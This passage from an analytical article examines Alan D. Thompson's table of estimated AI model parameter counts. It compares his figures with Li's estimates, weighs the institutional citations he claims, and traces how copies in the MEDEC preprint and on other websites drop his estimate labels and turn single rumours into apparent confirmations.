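| o1 | 200B | 3,500B | 1,200–10,300B | 17.5 times |
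| GPT-4 Turbo | 70B | 630B | 211–1,900B | 9 times |
| GPT-4.1 | 300B | 2,200B | 719–6,400B | 7.3 times |
| o3 | 600B | 3,000B | 1,000–8,900B | 5 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6,000B | 1,400B | 478–4,200B | 4.3 times |
| GPT-4o | 200B | 720B | 241–2,100B | 3.6 times |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,000B | 9,700B | 3,200–28,700B | 3.2 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400B | 1,200B | 387–3,400B | 3 times |
| GPT-5.4 | 3,000B | 1,000B | 348–3,100B | 3 times |
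| GPT-4 (leaked) | 1,760B | 666B | 223–2,000B | 2.6 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80B | 207B | 69–617B | 2.6 times |
| GPT-5.1 | 3,000B | 1,300B | 450–4,000B | 2.3 times |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,000B | 1,300B | 417–3,800B | 2.3 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,000B | 1,700B | 579–5,100B | 1.7 times |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5,000B | 3,200B | 1,100–9,500B | 1.6 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5,000B | 3,400B | 1,100–10,000B | 1.5 times |
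| Qwen3-Max (disclosed) | 1,000B | 685B | 229–2,000B | 1.5 times |
| Grok-3 (disclosed) | 3,000B | 2,100B | 715–6,300B | 1.4 times |
| GPT-5 | 3,000B | 4,100B | 1,400–12,100B | 1.4 times |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5,000B | 4,000B | 1,400–12,000B | 1.3 times |
| Grok-4 (disclosed) | 3,000B | 3,200B | 1,100–9,400B | 1.1 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5,000B | 5,300B | 1,800–15,600B | 1.1 times |

Excluding the three disclosed sizes and the leaked one leaves 18 of Thompson's own estimates. Six are within a factor of two of Li's, and seven fall outside Li's intervals. The two sets of estimates agree most closely for recent Claude Opus models and least for the models OpenAI released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, where Thompson's are always much lower than Li's.

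The estimate for GPT-4 Turbo is probably the weakest of those. Thompson's figures imply that OpenAI shrank GPT-4 from 1,760B parameters to 70B within eight months, yet the two models scored 54.8 and 54.5 percent in Li's test. A model one twenty-fifth the size would be unlikely to retain nearly all of GPT-4's factual knowledge, so 70B is probably far too low for GPT-4 Turbo's total parameter count, whatever the exact size of GPT-4.

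The case of o1 is less clear. Thompson gives it 200B and cites Erdil's matching estimate for Epoch AI as an outside check. Li's interval for o1 starts at 1.2T, three times the 400B at the top of Erdil's range. But Thompson also lists GPT-4o at 200B, and o1 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o in Li's test. If the two models are about the same size, o1's reasoning or extra training must have improved its recall, and Li's method overstates its size. The Grok results show that this can happen, though on a smaller scale.

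The two approaches may also measure different things. Prices mostly reflect active parameters, so for a very sparse model, an estimate based on prices could be lower than one based on how many facts the model recalls. This might explain part of the gap for OpenAI's models, but Thompson's column is supposed to list total parameters.

Thompson's explanation is that Li measures "effective knowledge capacity", which can be higher than the parameter count when a company trains a model on denser data. He adds that Li's figures for GPT-4 and o1 are below the widely reported ones. That is true of GPT-4, but Li's figure for o1 is more than seventeen times Thompson's.

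Of the four models in Thompson's comparison, Grok-3 and Grok-4 already had disclosed sizes, so they test only Li's method. Thompson's table listed GPT-5 at 1,700B in February and 3,000B by June, and Li's paper came out in between. Over the same months, Thompson's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 400B, below Li's interval, to 1,000B, inside it. Thompson may have had other reasons for both changes, but the agreement is weaker evidence because he could have seen Li's results first. Claude Opus 4.6 provides the best evidence of the four, because Thompson already listed it at 5,000B in February, two months before Li published an estimate of 5,300B.

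## Who cites the table and what happens to its numbers

The *Models Table* page describes the table as "trusted by" MIT, Harvard, Apple and Microsoft, and cites one research paper for each in a footnote. Universities and companies don't normally approve the references in their researchers' papers, so these citations show that a few researchers at each institution found something useful on Thompson's site, not that their employers have adopted his figures.

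The MIT paper is *Is there 'secret sauce' in large language model development?* (2026), by Mertens and Neil Thompson (not Alan D. Thompson). The Harvard paper is *Prescriptive scaling reveals the evolution of language model capabilities* (2026), by authors at Harvard and Stanford. The page gives only a reference for each, which doesn't show whether the paper took a disclosed size, an estimate or something else. Alan Thompson wrote in *o1* (September 2024) that Apple had used him as its "primary source for model sizes" in a new paper. This is presumably *UI-JEPA* (2024), by researchers at Apple and Stanford, which is about inferring what people want from their on-screen activity.

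Thompson describes these citations more strongly in some places than in others. In his CV, *Technical highlights*, he simply labels the Apple and Microsoft papers "Citation". On his page about OpenAI's o3 model, he says his work "guides official AI policy" for Microsoft, Harvard, MIT, the UN and the G7 (Thompson, 2024). The published citations don't support this claim, though he may have other grounds for it, since he lists government clients and says many of his contracts are confidential.

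The G7 citation is for Thompson's paper *What's in GPT-5?* rather than the table. His CV lists a 2024 "G7 AI document" that cites his analysis of the GPT-5 dataset, with a link to an expert panel's report on the Italian finance ministry's website. On his methodology page, Thompson shortens this to "cited by the G7". The paper covers the model's likely training data as well as its size, but by his own description the panel cited the dataset analysis, so the citation is not evidence that the G7 relies on his model sizes. The CV also lists a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US economics institute, that cites his overview of ChatGPT.

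### The model sizes in MEDEC

In the Microsoft paper, *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could find and correct medical errors in clinical notes. The researchers, from Microsoft and the University of Washington, collected 3,848 texts, inserted one error into slightly more than half of them, and compared the models with two doctors. Model sizes were only background information, but the preprint gave one for every model tested except Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table below compares its figures for closed models with Thompson's.

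| Model | MEDEC preprint | Models Table, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8B | 8B |
| o1-mini | 100B | Not listed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 175B | 400B |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 175B | 20B |
| GPT-4o | 200B | 200B |
| o1-preview | 300B | 200B |
| GPT-4 | 1,760B | 1,760B |

Ben Abacha and colleagues put an approximation sign before each of these figures. They explained that developers had not disclosed the exact sizes of several models and that most of the numbers were estimates, and they referred readers to the developers' documentation. But they credited five sources in one footnote, starting with Thompson's page on o1, so readers can't tell which figure came from which source.

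Only three of the seven figures match Thompson's table, and not all of those originated with him. GPT-4's 1,760B comes from the June 2023 rumour, and GPT-4o mini's 8B probably comes from a remark comparing it to another model. Only GPT-4o's 200B may have started with Thompson. The preprint also differs from the page it cites, where Thompson put o1 at 200B and GPT-3.5 Turbo at 20B. He took the 20B figure from another Microsoft paper, which he says the company published in October 2023 and quickly withdrew.

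On that page, Thompson assumed the 200B figure for GPT-4o. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview, four times the $15 it charged for GPT-4o. Thompson reasoned that o1 could be the same size as GPT-4o but do four times as much computation for each answer, so if GPT-4o was a dense 200B model, o1 could be one too. He added that he had no inside information and that "any estimates remain speculative". The preprint gave GPT-4o's size as "~200B" and did not present it as an assumption.

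Ben Abacha and colleagues also used the sizes to organise their main results table, under headings for models of 7–8B, about 100–300B and about 1.7T. The headings don't indicate that most of the sizes are estimates, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is in the middle group although the paper gives no size for it. This layout encourages comparisons that the evidence can't support. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected errors with 70.2 percent accuracy and GPT-4 with 65.7 percent, so Claude appears to have beaten a model ten times its size. With Thompson's figure of 400B for Claude, GPT-4 would be just over four times its size.

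*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) no longer gives model sizes in the version published by the Association for Computational Linguistics, which also drops the size headings and the footnote. This version adds another model, DeepSeek-R1, but the earlier models' accuracy scores are unchanged because none of them depended on size. The Models Table page links to this version as its evidence of Microsoft's trust, so readers who follow the link won't find any estimates of model size.

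### How one figure comes to look like several

Because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and runs OpenAI's models on its own servers, readers could easily mistake the preprint's estimates for inside information. People in online discussions have called the preprint a leak of GPT-4o's size. Howarth, in *Number of Parameters in GPT-4 (Latest Data)*, a June 2025 page on the marketing site Exploding Topics, wrote that the paper "appeared to confirm" the sizes of several leading models. Howarth gave 175B for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, crediting a publication called AI Exploration Journey, and wrote that the Microsoft paper "hinted at" 200B for GPT-4o. Howarth does not mention Thompson or the researchers' warning that most of the numbers were estimates.

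Howarth also treats repetition as confirmation for GPT-4. The page cites the programmer George Hotz for the June 2023 rumour and lists others who supported it, including Soumith Chintala, an engineer at Meta, who Howarth says "confirmed" it. But Chintala wrote that he "might have heard the same" and that people were passing such information around. If he and Hotz had heard the same rumour, they count as one source. Howarth then reconciles the rumour of eight experts with the later leak of sixteen by stating that each of the eight contains two, but neither the rumour nor the leak described that arrangement.

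The 8B figure for GPT-4o mini probably spread in a similar way. Howarth traces it to a July 2024 TechCrunch article that compared the model to Llama 3 8B and two other small models. The comparison was about the general class of model, but Thompson, the MEDEC team and Howarth all give the figure as 8B.

AI research tools can repeat the same mistake. In *How many parameters does GPT-5 have?*, Bowdon describes asking OpenAI's Deep Research in 2025 to find the sizes of closed models. Deep Research found one medical preprint that described GPT-4o mini as about the size of an 8B Llama model, and presented this as established fact. Bowdon traced the claim to an offhand comment that OpenAI's marketing team reportedly emailed to a journalist. If the TechCrunch article was based on the same comment, every appearance of the 8B figure may come from one email.

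Bowdon then made new estimates by fitting the relationship between size and test scores on open models. This gave 26B for GPT-4o, about an eighth of Thompson's figure, and between 57B and 635B for GPT-5, depending on how much reasoning the user had selected. The GPT-5 range can't be right if that setting changes only how long the same model works. The method is rough, but its results are independent of Thompson's and differ widely from his. Separate estimates of closed models often disagree like this, so when several websites all give exactly 1,760B for GPT-4, they have probably copied the number from each other or from the same rumour.

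Erdil's estimate of about 200B for o1, which Thompson offers as an outside check, supports Thompson's figure better than any number of websites that repeat it, because Erdil did a separate calculation. But two analysts who make the same assumption, such as a typical profit margin on each token, can reach the same wrong answer.

### Copies without the italics

Thompson marks his estimates in italics, which disappear when someone copies his numbers as plain text. In February 2026, *LLM Timeline* listed Grok 4.2 at "3000B" in the same form as every disclosed size, though Thompson's own note, "No details provided", appeared beside it. The copied notes for other models are more helpful. The entry for Baidu's ERNIE-5.0 describes its 2.4T parameters as "confirmed" and links to a news report.

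The website also tags Grok 4.2 as "open", along with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the public can't download their weights. Its total of 642 "open weights" models out of 769 is therefore too high. The site's developer probably converted Thompson's green mark, which means only that the public can use a model, into a claim about its weights. The "open" tag makes the missing italics more misleading. Anyone can count the parameters of a model with open weights, so a reader who sees "open" next to "3000B" could reasonably assume that someone has done so.

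A plain-text version of *LLM Timeline* from April 2026 has different errors. For many models, it repeats the name where the size should be, so Grok 4.2 is listed with "Grok 4.2" parameters. Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice, once as open and once as closed. The file's stated total is more than 3,937 models, over four times as many as Thompson tracks, but the only source it names is his table. A reader who copies a size from it therefore can't be sure that the figure is Thompson's.

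Thompson himself omits the estimate label in the plain-text list on the *Models Table* page, where "DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1600B)", a disclosed size, looks the same as "GPT-5.5 (3000B)", an estimate. Search engines and AI tools are more likely to read this text than the formatting in a spreadsheet, so they may present both numbers as fact. A separate column containing the word "estimate" would survive copying much better than italics.

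Old copies add to the confusion because Thompson revises his figures. *LLM Timeline* and the spring copy of Thompson's list both gave 3,000B for Grok 4.2. A reader who found that figure in both places, and in an article based on either one, might have counted three sources for a single estimate. Thompson had cut the estimate to 500B by June, so someone who compares the new table with an old copy might now conclude that two analysts disagree, when both numbers are Thompson's.

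### Why people use the table anyway

The table saves researchers who study several hundred models from having to find each size in a separate paper, announcement or download page. Thompson updates it quickly. Many of the sizes are disclosed, and researchers can follow the table's links to check them at the source. Unlabelled estimates are rarely a problem for a study limited to models with public weights.

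The spreadsheet shows which figures are estimates, and most of the confusion described here arose after others copied the numbers from it. Thompson did not decide how the MEDEC team credited its sources or which labels *LLM Timeline* kept. But his plain-text list and his claims about institutional trust make it easier for readers to overestimate how certain the numbers are.

For closed models, the alternative to an estimate is often no figure. Omitting the figure was the better choice for MEDEC, whose results did not depend on model size, but an estimate can help someone who needs a rough idea of how much hardware a model requires. Writers who use an estimate can say in the same sentence who made it and that the developer has not disclosed the size, for example: "Thompson estimated in June 2026 that GPT-5.5 had about 3T parameters; OpenAI has not disclosed its size." Unlike italics, those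 words remain when someone copies the sentence.
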